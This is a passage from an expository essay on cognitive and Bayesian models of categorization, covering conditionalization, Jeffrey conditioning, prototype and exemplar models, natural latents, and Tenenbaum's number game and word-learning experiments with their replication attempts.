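If people do learn like this, conditionalization describes them only indirectly. A learner with one particle uses Bayesian probabilities to place each thing, but she keeps only one grouping instead of spreading her credence over several. Many such learners together come close to the correct posterior, so conditionalization may describe the whole population better than any individual learner. A good fit also doesn't show that people are using Anderson's probabilities, since *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory* (2026) explains several classic experiments, including one by Smith and Minda, at least as well as Anderson's model does.

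### Predicting from the likeliest kind

People usually classify something in order to predict something else about it. Suppose that 20% of the poisonous mushrooms turn blue when cut, and 90% of the edible ones. The forager, whose credence is 0.70 that hers is poisonous, should average over both possibilities:

P(turns blue) = 0.70 × 0.2 + 0.30 × 0.9 = 0.41

If she assumed it was poisonous, she would put the probability at 0.2. Anderson proposed that people average, but Gregory Murphy and Brian Ross have found in a long series of experiments that they often don't.

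Murphy and Ross's early experiments used short stories or displays of drawings in which a thing might belong to more than one kind. Changing the less likely kind generally did not affect people's predictions, and Ross and Murphy, in *Category-based predictions*, found that people who read such stories relied on one kind even when the uncertainty was emphasized. But the lack of an effect could have other explanations, so Murphy and Ross, in *Uncertainty in Category-Based Induction*, introduced a method that can show from a single answer whether someone used one kind or several.

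In one version, people see coloured shapes that several children have supposedly drawn. Federico has drawn seven squares and Cyrus four. The experimenter then describes a new square and asks who probably drew it, how likely that is, and what colour it is. Most of Federico's squares are one colour, but another colour is more common if you count Cyrus's squares too. People put the probability that Federico drew the new square at about 65%, so they knew that it could have been Cyrus, but only 30% of their predictions took Cyrus into account. Of the 47 participants, 22 consistently based their predictions on one child's drawings and 7 on both children's.

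In *Reasoning with uncertain categories*, Murphy, Chen and Ross randomly assigned 48 people either to name the most likely child and give a probability, or to give a probability for every child. The predictions took both children into account 34% of the time in the first group and 69% in the second, although both groups gave the most likely child a probability of nearly 70%. Murphy and colleagues think the longer question helped because people kept the other child in mind, not because they learned the principle of averaging.

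This counts against the claim that people make predictions by Bayesian calculation, but it does not show that they misjudge which kind a thing belongs to. Many participants had a reasonable credence about who drew the square but did not use it in their predictions, much like the system that assigned a probability near 1 to a jar's holding poison and still classified it as safe.

The failure also depends on the task. In *Eyetracking Reveals Multiple-Category Use in Induction*, Chen, Ross and Murphy recorded where people looked as they anticipated the movement of objects of different shapes, and found that their eye movements combined information from several kinds. An answer based on one kind is also not always a mistake. When a quantity is probably near 75 or near 55, a guess of 65 is likely to be wrong. The Psychonomic Society's *The uncompromising red of a Ferrari* describes experiments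 by Elizaveta Konovalova and Gaël Le Mens in which one kind suggested the first of these values and another kind the second. People answered with one or the other and never with something in between, but Anderson's model still fitted their answers better than two rivals.

### The regress of application

The forager's inference began with white gills and a ring, but identifying those features is also classification. Immanuel Kant raised a general form of this problem in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). He argued that a person can know a rule without being able to tell whether a case falls under it. More rules cannot supply that ability, because applying them would also require judgment. Kant concluded that judgment is a talent people can practise but cannot be taught. A doctor may know every rule of medicine and still fail to see which one applies to the patient.

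Against the Bayesian account of classification, the argument goes like this:

1. To infer a thing's kind from its features, an agent must judge that it has those features.
2. To judge that it has a feature, such as white gills, is to classify part of it under a kind, such as white things.
3. If agents make every classification by inference from features, then they need an earlier classification for each one, without end.
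4. Nobody can complete an endless series of classifications.
5. Therefore agents make some classifications without inferring them from features they have already classified.

Using probabilities does not avoid the conclusion. A forager who is only 80% sure that the gills are white is still applying the concept of white. If she instead treats whiteness as another hidden variable and infers it from how the gills look in this light, she has to classify that look.

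Lupyan points out that people often have to learn the features themselves, so the series also cannot stop at a fixed stock of basic features. A child learning to read may first see an M as an arrangement of upright and slanting lines, and later as a single thing. What counts as a feature for her depends on which kinds she has already learned.

The argument seems valid to me, but its conclusion is only that agents cannot infer all classifications, which leaves open that they infer most of them.

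### Jeffrey's candlelight

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey thought that Bayesians should accept this conclusion. In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, he remarks that the senses are not telegraph lines along which the world sends us sentences. He borrows an example in which someone is about to play a recording of Shakespeare and knows that the reader is either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud. When the listener hears the voice, their credence that it is Gielgud's rises from about 0.5 to about 0.9. Something definite about the sound justifies the change, but the listener cannot put it into words and would not recognize a correct description if someone else gave one. Jeffrey thought that people recognize friends' faces and familiar foods in the same way.

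Ordinary conditionalization cannot represent this, because the listener has no proposition E to become certain of. Jeffrey's rule starts instead from new credences in a set of alternatives, E_1, E_2 and so on, exactly one of which is true:

P_new(A) = P_new(E_1) × P(A | E_1) + P_new(E_2) × P(A | E_2) + ...

Jeffrey's best-known example is a piece of cloth seen by candlelight, which might be green, blue or violet. Suppose a shopkeeper is looking for the cloth that a customer ordered. Her credence that this is the right cloth is 0.8 if it is green, 0.2 if it is blue and 0.1 if it is violet. Before looking, she gives the colours credences of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, so her credence that she has the right cloth is 0.34. A glimpse by candlelight changes the colour credences to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Her new credence is

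0.7 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.61.

If the glimpse had made her certain of one colour, the rule would have given the same answer as conditionalization.

Jeffrey's rule thus lets an agent classify something tentatively without first classifying its features. It does not explain why the glimpse should move her credence in green to 0.7 rather than 0.5. She also needs the concepts of green, blue and violet before she looks, and Wu (2026) notes in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* that the rule does not explain how she acquired them.

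Choosing the alternatives is also difficult. The rule is correct only if the glimpse leaves the credences conditional on each alternative unchanged. Suppose that, before looking, the shopkeeper thinks the colour of the cloth has nothing to do with whether the candle is behind tinted glass, so her credence in tinted glass is the same whether or not the cloth is green. If she updates on the colours alone, these conditional credences stay equal, and the glass still seems irrelevant to her. But if she then discovers that the glass is tinted green, she should become less confident that the cloth is green. *The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning* concludes that she should update on much finer alternatives than the colours alone. Brian Miller, responding to the same problem, holds that conditionalization is only one part of a Bayesian account of learning from perception. *Jeffrey conditioning,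 rigidity, and the defeasible red jelly bean* defends the rule against this objection but accepts that the question of where the inputs come from remains.

### Ending the regress in trained perception

Jeffrey's examples suggest that the series of classifications ends in trained perception. Someone who has handled hundreds of mushrooms just sees that the gills are white. She may be wrong, and she may get better with practice, but she does not infer the color from premises.

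English speakers, for example, tell "b" from "p" by the delay between the release of air and the start of vocal cord vibration, according to Lupyan. Most of them have never heard of this delay, so they can hardly be using it as a premise. Experience affects the boundary between such sounds, which varies with the listener's native language, but chinchillas, which have no words to learn, respond to a similar boundary.

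In *Decision*, Jeffrey gives a more complicated case. While walking on Broadway, he and his wife gradually became sure that a man shaking hands was Mayor Dinkins of New York. They could have mentioned the police and the cameramen, though these might have been actors, but they could not have listed the sensations that convinced them.

Bayesian models of vision suggest that perception is itself a kind of inference. If so, the regress still ends, because the inference starts with the responses of cells in the eye, and a cell does not need the concept of brightness to respond to light. Either way, conditionalization works on something it did not produce, either the perceiver's judgment that the gills are white or the signals and hypotheses from which her visual system inferred it.

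I think the reply succeeds, but accepting it means accepting much of what Kant said, since a trained eye is very like a talent that improves with practice. The reply also works better for some kinds than for others. People can learn to see that gills are white, but they have to infer that an unfamiliar white powder is a poison, and the inference has to start from something they can perceive.

### Whether the same predictions require the same kinds

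Two foragers with equally good eyesight might sort the same mushrooms differently. Suppose Alice uses the poisonous and edible kinds from the first example, while Bob has never heard of them and sorts mushrooms only by gill colour. By Alice's figures, 14% of mushrooms have white gills. About 87% of the white-gilled mushrooms have a ring, and so do 80% of the others. If Bob has learned these proportions, he and Alice agree exactly about how often white gills and rings occur, separately and together. But Bob cannot work out Alice's kinds from his own, because a mushroom with white gills has only a 0.68 probability of being the poisonous kind.

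In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when this cannot happen. They imagine two Bayesian agents who make the same predictions about two parts of the world but may use different hidden variables, or "latents". Each agent's latent must satisfy a condition called mediation, which means that it fully explains the connection between the two parts, so that they are independent once its value is known. Alice's kinds satisfy mediation because gills and rings are independent within each kind. Bob's kinds also satisfy it, because gill colour never varies within any of them.

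Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever one Bob uses, only if hers also satisfies a condition called redundancy, which requires that each part of the world be enough on its own to determine the latent's value. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that meets both conditions "natural". Temperature is roughly natural for a gas at equilibrium in a container. Measuring any sizeable region gives the temperature of the whole, and once the temperature is known, the detailed state of one region provides almost no information about the state of another some distance away.

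The proof is short. If either part alone determines Alice's latent, then that latent is information the two parts share. Bob's latent accounts for everything they share, so it determines Alice's. Conversely, Bob can use one of the parts itself as his latent, as he does when he sorts mushrooms by their gills. Alice's latent is then a function of Bob's only if that part determines it. Since Bob can use either part, each one alone must determine Alice's latent. Wentworth and Lorell also prove a version in which the conditions hold only approximately.

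Alice's kinds fail the test because gill colour leaves her unsure of the species and a ring is almost no evidence. They would come much closer to passing if she had two large groups of features, each enough to identify the species almost every time, and if the groups were unrelated apart from their connection to the species. This may be why people who have never met often agree about dogs, since many different features of a dog would each be enough to identify it as one. But the theorem does not guarantee that a natural latent exists, and many sets of observations have none.

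When there is one, Bob may still not have Alice's concept. Under the theorem, the value of his latent fixes the value of hers, but he may never have worked hers out or had a word for it. The theorem also applies only if they agree on how to divide up what they observe. If Alice records gills as white or brown and Bob records them as dry or damp, they first have to settle what they are both looking at.

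## Comparing new cases with prototypes and remembered examples

The forager could calculate a credence for her mushroom because she knew what proportion of each kind has white gills. Most people who can tell mushrooms apart don't know these proportions. They judge a new mushroom by how much it resembles the many they have handled before. In prototype models, they compare it with a summary of each kind, and in exemplar models, with the members they remember.

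### Two ways of measuring resemblance

In *Prototypes in the Mist*, Smith and Minda (1998) tested a simple version of each model on features that are either present (1) or absent (0). In both versions, a person divides a fixed amount of attention among the features, so each feature k has a weight w_k, and the weights sum to 1.

In the prototype model, a thing's similarity to a prototype is the sum of the weights of the features on which the two match. Smith and Minda used pairs of prototypes that differed on every feature. A thing's similarities to the two prototypes therefore always summed to 1, and could serve as the probabilities of choosing each kind. They also allowed for guessing. If a person guesses on a proportion G of trials, then

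P(choose A) = G/2 + (1 − G) × (similarity to A's prototype).

The leading exemplar model is Robert Nosofsky's generalized context model (1986). It starts with the distance between the new thing x and a remembered thing y:

d(x, y) = w_1 × |x_1 − y_1| + w_2 × |x_2 − y_2| + ...

Similarity falls off exponentially with this distance:

s(x, y) = exp(−c × d(x, y))

The number c, called the sensitivity, sets how steep the fall is. Roger Shepard had found the same exponential curve in many experiments on how far a response to one stimulus extends to others. Finally, the choice rule adds up the similarities. If S_A is the new thing's total similarity to the remembered members of A, and S_B its total similarity to those of B, then

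P(choose A) = S_A / (S_A + S_B).

The two models can disagree. Suppose the forager remembers three edible mushrooms and three poisonous ones. She picks a new mushroom with white gills, a ring and a swollen base, but no scales or smell. She attends equally to all five features, so each has a weight of 0.2. If c is 5, each mismatch multiplies the similarity by exp(−1), or about 0.37.

| Remembered mushroom | White gills | Ring | Swollen base | Scales | Smell | Mismatches with the new one | Similarity |
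|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edible 1 | no | no | no | no | no | 3 | 0.050 |
| Edible 2 | no | no | no | no | yes | 4 | 0.018 |
| Edible 3 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | 1 | 0.368 |
| Poisonous 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 2 | 0.135 |
| Poisonous 2 | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | 3 | 0.050 |
| Poisonous 3 | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | 3 | 0.050 |

Each prototype has the features that most mushrooms of its kind have, so the edible prototype has none of the five features and the poisonous prototype has all of them. The new mushroom matches the poisonous prototype on three of the five features, so the prototype model, with no guessing, gives a probability of 0.6 that she calls it poisonous. In the exemplar model, the new mushroom's total similarity is 0.436 to the edible mushrooms and 0.235 to the poisonous ones, so the probability that she calls it edible is 0.65. The models disagree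 because the third edible mushroom, which is atypical and looks poisonous, is very similar to the new mushroom but has no effect on the prototype. When c is 10, close matches count for even more, and the probability of "edible" rises to 0.86.

### Both models as estimates of a likelihood

To use Bayes's theorem, the forager needs the probability of the mushroom's features given each kind, which she has to estimate from the mushrooms she has seen. In *Categorization as probability density estimation*, Ashby and Alfonso-Reese (1995) analysed models of classification as ways of making this estimate.

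The exemplar model corresponds to a method that assumes little about the shape of a kind. The learner places a small hump of probability around each remembered member, with a height at x proportional to s(x, y), and averages the humps. If she remembers n_A members of kind A, her estimate of P(x | A) is S_A / (Z × n_A), where Z is the constant that makes each hump sum to 1. If she remembers n things altogether, she can estimate how common A is by n_A / n. Multiplying these gives

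P(x | A) × P(A) ≈ S_A / (Z × n_A) × n_A / n = S_A / (Z × n).

The same calculation for B gives S_B / (Z × n). When she divides the result for A by the sum of the two results, Z and n cancel, leaving Nosofsky's choice rule. Someone who follows the rule therefore behaves like a Bayesian who has estimated the likelihoods this way and gives the more frequent kind a higher prior probability.

A prototype model corresponds to assuming that each kind's distribution has a single peak around its centre, so the learner has to estimate only the peak's location and width. A version of Smith and Minda's formula with exponential similarity fits this description, though their additive formula does not quite fit. With c = 5 and equal priors, the exponential version gives the new mushroom a 0.73 probability of being poisonous.

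Ashby and Alfonso-Reese stress consistency, the statistical property that an estimate approaches the truth as examples accumulate. The single-hump estimate is consistent only if the kind really has that shape. Averaging many humps is consistent for almost any shape, provided the learner narrows the humps as she sees more examples, but it can be badly wrong when she has seen only a few. A sensible learner might therefore start with something like a prototype and rely more on individual cases later.

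Neither model is more Bayesian than the other. They differ about the likelihoods, which conditionalization takes as given.

### Memories as a sample from the prior

Shi, Griffiths and colleagues (2010), in *Exemplar models as a mechanism for performing Bayesian inference*, found a further connection, which concerns how an agent might arrive at a posterior. Suppose the forager sees her mushroom imperfectly, in bad light. Its appearance is x, and it could really be any of many exact sorts of mushroom, y. Let f(y) be 1 if sort y is poisonous and 0 if it is not. Then

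P(poisonous | x) = sum of f(y) × P(x | y) × P(y) / sum of P(x | y) × P(y),

where both sums run over every possible sort y.

Each sum is an average weighted by the prior P(y). The average height of a population can be estimated by measuring a random sample, and the same trick works here. If y_1, y_2, ..., y_m are m cases drawn at random according to the prior, then

P(poisonous | x) ≈ [f(y_1) × P(x | y_1) + ... + f(y_m) × P(x | y_m)] / [P(x | y_1) + ... + P(x | y_m)].

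The prior no longer appears in the formula, because common sorts turn up more often in the sample. Statisticians call this method importance sampling. If the forager's remembered mushrooms are the sample, and their similarity to the new one is proportional to the likelihood P(x | y), then the formula is the same as the choice rule, which divides the new mushroom's total similarity to the remembered poisonous ones by its total similarity to all the remembered ones.

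So a person could come close to the right posterior without representing a prior or going through the hypotheses one by one. She would only have to recall past cases, and recall those that resemble the new one more strongly. But this works only if her memories are a fair sample. Someone who remembers every poisoning she has heard of and few of the harmless mushrooms will be too afraid of new mushrooms.

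Shi and Griffiths, in *Neural Implementation of Hierarchical Bayesian Inference by Importance Sampling*, suggest that neurons could do the same thing. Each cell would respond most to one value of a stimulus, and more cells would be tuned to the more common values. The visual cortex does have more cells tuned to horizontal and vertical lines than to slanted ones, consistent with how often people see such lines.

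Shi and colleagues simulated five tasks to see how many memories a person would need. In one task, experimenters had told people how long a cake had been in the oven, or how much a film had earned so far, and asked them to predict the total. With five remembered cases per simulated person, the simulated predictions differed from people's by 8.3 on a scale that adjusts for the different units. With fifty cases, the difference was 6.7, close to the 6.3 for exact Bayesian inference.

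In another task, people briefly saw a drawing of a fish and then reproduced its width from memory. Their answers shifted towards the widths they had seen before, as Bayesian inference predicts. But a model that combined the current fish with only the one before it fitted these errors better than a model that used every earlier fish (mean squared error of 15.5 against 29.9). This favours the sampling account over exact updating, at least for this task.

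The approximation becomes unreliable when the evidence is very informative. If the evidence rules out almost everything the forager remembers, her answer depends on the one or two cases that remain. The problem did not arise in Shi and colleagues' tasks, which all involved at most a handful of observations. The method also needs a fixed set of hypotheses, so it is unsuitable for Anderson's learner, whose possible groupings multiply with each new object.

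In the task that most resembled learning a concept, people saw a few whole numbers and judged which others belonged to the same set. The exact model used 6,412 hypotheses, and a simulated person with fifty of them chosen at random did about as well. But the stored items were rules such as "square numbers", not remembered cases. After seeing 81, 25, 4 and 36, people reliably thought of squares, while a simulated person's random sample sometimes lacked that rule. Sampling can explain how someone makes these judgments using only a few of the rules she knows, but not how she learned what a square number is or why she thinks of squares when she needs them.

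### Whether people switch from prototypes to exemplars

People often classify a category's prototype more accurately than less typical members they have studied, even when they have never seen the prototype. This fits the view that people store prototypes, but exemplar models also predict it, because a prototype is similar to many members at once.

*A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory* describes a better test, which Medin and Schaffer designed in 1978. People learned to sort geometric figures with four two-valued features into two kinds. The prototype of the first kind was 1111. One member of that kind, 1110, shared three features with the prototype, while another, 1010, shared only two. However, 1010 was one feature away from two other members of its own kind and none of the other, while 1110 was one feature away from one member of its own kind and two of the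 other. People classified 1010 more accurately. An additive prototype model cannot explain this, because 1110 is at least as close to the prototype as 1010 whatever the attention weights.

Smith and Minda suspected that such experiments favoured exemplars because the kinds were small and hard to tell apart, and because researchers looked mainly at people who had finished learning. They taught students to sort fourteen nonsense words, such as "gafuzi" and "wysero", into two groups of seven. In one condition each group had a prototype, five words that differed from it by one letter, and an exception that differed by one letter from the other group's prototype. In their second experiment, sixteen students sorted these words forty times and got feedback after each answer.

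Smith and Minda fitted each model separately to each student's answers. In the first 168 trials, the prototype model had an average error of 0.47 and the exemplar model 0.56. In the last 168, the prototype model's error was 0.65 and the exemplar model's 0.30. The students kept putting the exceptions in the wrong group for more than two hundred trials, although they saw each exception sixteen times in those trials and heard a sound after every answer indicating whether it was right. If they had been using exemplar memories, they ought to have classified the exceptions correctly sooner.

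A third experiment used groups of only four words each, and the two groups were less distinct from each other. The prototype model never had an advantage. When the groups could not be separated by adding up features, its error by the end was 0.73, against 0.13 for the model based on remembered examples. So people do not always begin with prototypes. The prototype model's early advantage was not entirely reliable for larger groups either, since with groups that had no exceptions it appeared in the first experiment but not in the second.

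Defenders of exemplar models reply that a small change to the choice rule can produce the early pattern. They raise each total similarity to a power before comparing them, which makes the predicted choices more decisive. Suppose people attend equally to every letter in Smith and Minda's words, and each mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.6. The ordinary exemplar model then classifies the prototypes correctly 80% of the time and the exceptions 39% of the time. Cubing the totals changes these figures to 98% and 21%. Someone who used only exemplars could therefore appear to use prototypes, though the model needs an extra adjustable number to produce this result.

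Learners may not all move from prototypes to exemplars. *Are there representational shifts during category learning?* (2002) reports experiments that followed individuals as they learned and found differences in how they extended their knowledge to new items.

*A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory* proposes a single mechanism that could produce the shift. Its model stores what it learns in a tree, with individual cases at the tips and summaries of similar cases higher up. It builds the tree so that a thing's place in it is as informative as possible about the thing's features. In sixteen simulated runs of Smith and Minda's experiment, the model misclassified the exceptions at first and later classified them correctly.

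The timing of the shift depends on a smoothing setting, which controls the strength of the model's prior assumption that all features are equally likely. With the setting at 2, the model's classification of the exceptions did not improve for the first few stages. Below 0.6, the model classified them correctly from the first stage, and other values delayed the change until after the experiment ended. The modellers chose 2 because it reproduced the effect, so the result shows that one mechanism can produce the shift but is weak evidence that people use it.

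Bennett and Gobet (2025), in *Automatic Adaptation to Concept Complexity and Subjective Natural Concepts*, review decades of experiments in which exemplar models did better than prototype models, particularly for artificial kinds with complicated boundaries. They point out that this advantage did not carry over to a study of over 500,000 human classifications of 10,000 natural images in ten kinds. Experiments with fourteen nonsense words may therefore be a poor guide to how people recognize natural kinds such as dogs.

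### Whether more examples widen a kind

Suppose a new thing is equally similar, on average, to the members of two kinds. With four remembered members of each, the exemplar model gives a 50% chance of choosing each kind. With twelve members of the first and four of the second, the chance of choosing the first is 12/16, or 75%. Adding examples of a kind therefore widens the range of things likely to be classified under it, even if the new examples fall within the range of the old ones.

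Bayesian models of generalization usually predict the reverse. If a kind extended much further than the examples a learner has seen, she would expect to have seen some from further out by now. More examples from the same range should therefore make her less willing to generalize beyond that range.

Hendrickson, Perfors and colleagues (2019), in *Sample size, number of categories and sampling assumptions*, found both effects. They showed people rectangles containing a line and gave them either four or twelve examples of one kind, spread over the same range of positions or heights. In the first experiment (382 people analyzed), everyone also saw four examples of a second kind. The eight extra examples made people 7.4 percentage points more likely to put an intermediate rectangle in the first kind (uncertainty interval 2.5 to 12.5). When people instead gave a probability, the increase was only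 2 points, which could easily have been chance.

The second experiment, with 300 people, left out the second kind. Now the extra examples made people 13.3 points less likely to include the same intermediate rectangles and lowered their probability judgments by 12.4 points. Neither model, in its basic form, predicts the results of both experiments.

A Bayesian can explain the difference by people's assumptions about how the examples were collected. Twelve examples of one kind and four of another may show that the first is more common, which is a reason to classify more things under it. If someone deliberately picked twelve examples of a kind, the number of examples isn't evidence of how common the kind is, but their narrow range is still evidence of how much its members vary.

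Hendrickson and colleagues tested this by changing what people were told about how the examples were chosen. In their third experiment, people who heard that the experimenters had picked all the objects at random widened the larger kind. People who heard that a helpful teacher had chosen the eight extra examples from that kind classified things almost exactly as if they had seen only four. So the number of examples alone does not determine how people classify. If people had fully accepted that the teacher chose the extra examples deliberately, they should have narrowed the kind, but they did not.

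An earlier study did find narrowing with two kinds. In *The role of sampling assumptions in generalization with multiple categories*, Vong, Hendrickson and colleagues (2013) gave people temperatures at which one or two types of bacteria had survived in food. People drew tighter boundaries when told that scientists had selected the examples than when told that an automated process had. In a follow-up that used the story about scientists and gave many more examples, people tightened their boundaries further, whether there were one or two types. But people answered questions about only one of the two types, which may have led them to think about it on its own.

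Bayesian models can fit these results once the modeller specifies how people think the examples were chosen. But as Hendrickson and colleagues acknowledge, the models don't explain why people make one assumption when they see two kinds and another when they see only one.

### Similar in what respect

The philosopher Nelson Goodman objected to explanations that rely on similarity because any two things are alike in countless respects. A mushroom and a bicycle, for example, both weigh less than one tonne, less than two tonnes, and so on. Saying that the forager classifies a mushroom as poisonous because it is similar to other poisonous mushrooms therefore explains nothing until we say which respects count. Goodman thought that once we specify those respects, they explain the classification and similarity adds little.

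The attention weights partly answer this objection, because they specify how much each respect counts, but the classification depends on which weights are chosen. Suppose the forager remembers the same six mushrooms but gives weights of 0.3 each to gills, ring and base and only 0.05 each to scales and smell. With c at 5, the exemplar model now gives a probability of 0.52 that she calls the new mushroom poisonous, whereas before it favoured "edible". If she instead gives 0.1 each to the first three features and 0.35 each to scales and smell, the probability of "edible" rises to 0.87, and the prototype model now favours "edible" as well. Her memories and the formulas are the same throughout, so these changes come from the weights alone.

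Learning can set the weights. In ALCOVE, John Kruschke's extension of Nosofsky's model (1992), the learner shifts attention after each mistake towards features that would have reduced the error. A forager who keeps making mistakes by neglecting the gills comes to weigh them more heavily. This answers Goodman, because the outcomes of earlier classifications determine which respects matter, without a prior judgment of overall similarity. It also goes further than Hume's account of the marble globe, which didn't explain how someone picks the resemblance that matters.

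A Bayesian can give a similar account by treating similarity as a likelihood. The weight of a feature then reflects how unlikely the new mushroom is to differ in that feature from the kind it belongs to. The forager can treat the weights as unknown and update her credences about them, but to do so she needs a prior over the weights and a list of features to weigh.

Reweighting cannot add a feature to that list. If the forager has never noticed spore prints, she cannot learn to attend to them by shifting attention among gills, rings and smells. The objection therefore applies here too, since the modeller chose five features out of countless possible ones. Learning from mistakes also requires someone or something to correct them, and that correction already depends on a distinction between edible and poisonous mushrooms.

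Bennett and Gobet make a related criticism of models of how people classify rocks. Researchers gave these models either people's judgments of how similar pairs of rocks were or ratings of features such as shininess and roughness. The models then predicted the classifications well, but the data already contained much of the expertise. Bennett and Gobet point out that how experts judge two rocks to be similar is a vital part of what needs explaining.

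Their own model, CogAct, builds larger patterns, or "chunks", from simpler ones, and learns to classify literature, chess positions and music without similarity ratings or hand-made feature detectors. Goodman's question about which features matter still arises, but at a much earlier stage, because the model receives music as a written score, and whoever devised the notation had already decided that pitch and duration matter.

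## Learning what a word covers from a few examples

A child who hears someone call a Dalmatian a "fep" has to work out what else the word covers. It could cover only Dalmatians, all dogs or all animals, and she may never hear anyone say that something is not a fep. The psychologist Joshua Tenenbaum studied this problem with a game about numbers, where it is easy to count the things each possible meaning covers.

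### The number game

A hidden program accepts some of the whole numbers from 1 to 100 and rejects the others. The learner sees a few numbers that the program accepts and judges how likely it is to accept others. Shi and colleagues later used this task in one of their simulations.

Each hypothesis is a set of numbers that the program might accept. There are more than 10^30 such sets, so Tenenbaum's model considers only a small fraction of them. In *Computational Cognitive Science Lecture 9*, Lucas (2022) describes a version with 5,083 hypotheses. Most are intervals, such as the numbers from 23 to 34, and the rest are mathematical, such as odd numbers, primes, squares and multiples of ten. The mathematical hypotheses share half of the prior credence equally. The intervals share the other half, with medium-length intervals getting more than very short or very long ones.

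The learner assumes that the program draws its examples at random from the numbers it accepts. If a hypothesis h contains |h| numbers, each of them then has a probability of 1/|h| of being the next example. For n examples,

P(examples | h) = (1/|h|)^n if h contains all of them, and 0 if it does not.

Tenenbaum's size principle is that, among the hypotheses that fit the examples, smaller ones have a higher likelihood, and their advantage grows with every example.

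Suppose the first example is 60. There are 10 multiples of ten and 50 even numbers, so the likelihood is 1/10 on the first hypothesis and 1/50 on the second. Since the two have the same prior, the learner should now think "multiples of ten" five times as probable as "even numbers". If the next three examples are 80, 10 and 30, each multiplies the ratio by five, and it reaches 5^4, or 625 to 1. All four examples are even, so none of them rules out "even numbers", but they would be very unlikely to all end in zero if the program accepted every even number.

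### Graded and all-or-nothing answers

The learner can make a prediction without settling on one hypothesis. Her credence that the program accepts a new number is the sum of the posteriors of all the hypotheses that contain that number. For example, suppose she considers only four hypotheses and gives them equal priors.

| Hypothesis | Size | Posterior after 60 | Posterior after 60, 80, 10, 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
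| Multiples of ten | 10 | 0.455 | 0.940 |
| Multiples of five | 20 | 0.227 | 0.059 |
| Numbers from 51 to 70 | 20 | 0.227 | 0 |
| Even numbers | 50 | 0.091 | 0.002 |

After seeing only 60, she has a credence of 0.77 that the program accepts 20, 0.45 that it accepts 55, and 0.32 that it accepts 62. After all four examples, these credences are 1, 0.06 and 0.002. They are intermediate while she divides her credence among several hypotheses, and move close to 0 or 1 once she gives nearly all of it to a single hypothesis.

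People's answers show the same pattern. According to Lucas, people who saw only 60 gave fairly even ratings, slightly higher for nearby numbers, even numbers and multiples of ten. Those who saw 60, 80, 10 and 30 rated the multiples of ten high and everything else near zero. Those who saw 60, 52, 57 and 55 gave ratings that fell off gradually with distance. The model predicts this too. The smallest interval that fits runs from 52 to 60 and contains nine numbers, while the interval from 50 to 62 contains thirteen. The likelihood of the first is only about four times that of the second, and many other intervals have likelihoods nearly as high, so no single interval dominates.

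Psychologists had often explained such results with two mechanisms, one for following rules and one for judging similarity, without saying when people use each. Tenenbaum's model explains them with a single mechanism. The learner's answers would not sharpen after 60, 80, 10 and 30 if she ignored the sizes of the hypotheses, and they would be all-or-nothing even after 60 alone if she relied only on the most probable hypothesis.

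### One Dalmatian or three

Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, applied the same reasoning to words. They showed 22 students either one or three photographs of things with a new name in another language, such as "fep", and asked them to pick out the other feps from 24 more photographs. The single example might be a Dalmatian, and the three examples might be three Dalmatians, three dogs of different breeds, or three different animals. Other trials used vegetables and vehicles.

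In a later experiment, 36 three- and four-year-olds answered yes-or-no questions about toys. The table shows the percentage of each sort of thing that people extended the word to, averaged over animals, vegetables and vehicles.

| Who | Examples | Same narrow kind (Dalmatians) | Rest of the middle kind (other dogs) | Rest of the broad kind (other animals) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | One | 96% | 76% | 9% |
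| Adults | Three of one narrow kind | 95% | 16% | 1% |
| Children | One | 96% | 40% | 17% |
| Children | Three of one narrow kind | 94% | 6% | 0% |

Two more Dalmatians as examples do not rule out "dog" as the meaning of "fep", but they made adults much less willing to call other dogs feps. Three dogs of different breeds raised the rate at which adults called other dogs feps to 91%.

The children who saw only one example heard the experimenter name it three times, so both groups heard the word equally often. The children therefore seem to have responded to the number of objects rather than the number of times they heard the name. This is hard to explain if children learn words only by associating them with features, because the features of dogs in general accompany the word "fep" every time, just as the features of Dalmatians do.

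To build the hypothesis space, Xu and Tenenbaum asked the students how similar pairs of the objects were, and had a computer group the objects into a tree of nested clusters. They treated each cluster as a possible meaning and measured its size by how much its members differed. The model's predictions correlated with the adults' choices at 0.89. This rose to 0.99 when Xu and Tenenbaum multiplied the prior of middle-level kinds such as "dog" by ten, a figure they chose to fit the data. The same change did not improve the fit for children.

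### Attempts to repeat the result

Spencer, Perone and colleagues (2011), in *Learning Words*, suspected that the effect came from seeing three nearly identical things side by side, which draws attention to the details they share. When they showed the three examples together, they found the same narrowing, with people choosing 48% of the other members of the middle kind after one example and 11% after three. When they showed the examples one at a time, for a second each, the effect reversed, and people chose 31% after one example and 53% after three. This reversal is hard to explain with the size principle, which takes no account of whether the examples appear together.

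However, Spencer and colleagues had also changed the order of the trials. In *Still Suspicious*, Lewis and Frank (2018) varied order and timing separately in twelve experiments with fifty people each. When the trials with one example came first, three examples led to much narrower choices, whether people saw them together or in sequence. When the trials with three examples came first, this effect disappeared, and it reversed slightly when people saw the examples in sequence.

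Lewis and Frank suggest that people who had already seen three green peppers treated the single pepper in a later trial as a fourth example, which would explain why they generalized narrowly from it. But if so, it should have mattered whether the fourth pepper had the same name as the first three, and it did not. Lewis and Frank think people may have paid little attention to the names. Their explanation for the slight reversal is also speculative.

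The order of conditions cannot affect the results if different people see different conditions. Goldberg, Emberson and Treves (2015), in *Experiments test whether sequential vs. simultaneous presentation (1) or identical exemplars (2)*, used such a design and found narrowing with both ways of showing the examples. The effect therefore seems real, at least in adults, although the model does not determine what people will count as a new example.

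The model predicts that children who know more about kinds will generalize more narrowly from three matching examples, because they can tell narrow kinds from broader ones. But Jenkins, Samuelson and colleagues (2015), in *Non-Bayesian Noun Generalization in 3- to 5-Year-Old Children*, found that these children generalized more broadly than both adults and children who knew less. The model could not reproduce this result even when they built its tree from children's own similarity judgments. They acknowledge that a Bayesian model might succeed if it also included what children know about the structure of words.

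### How the examples were chosen

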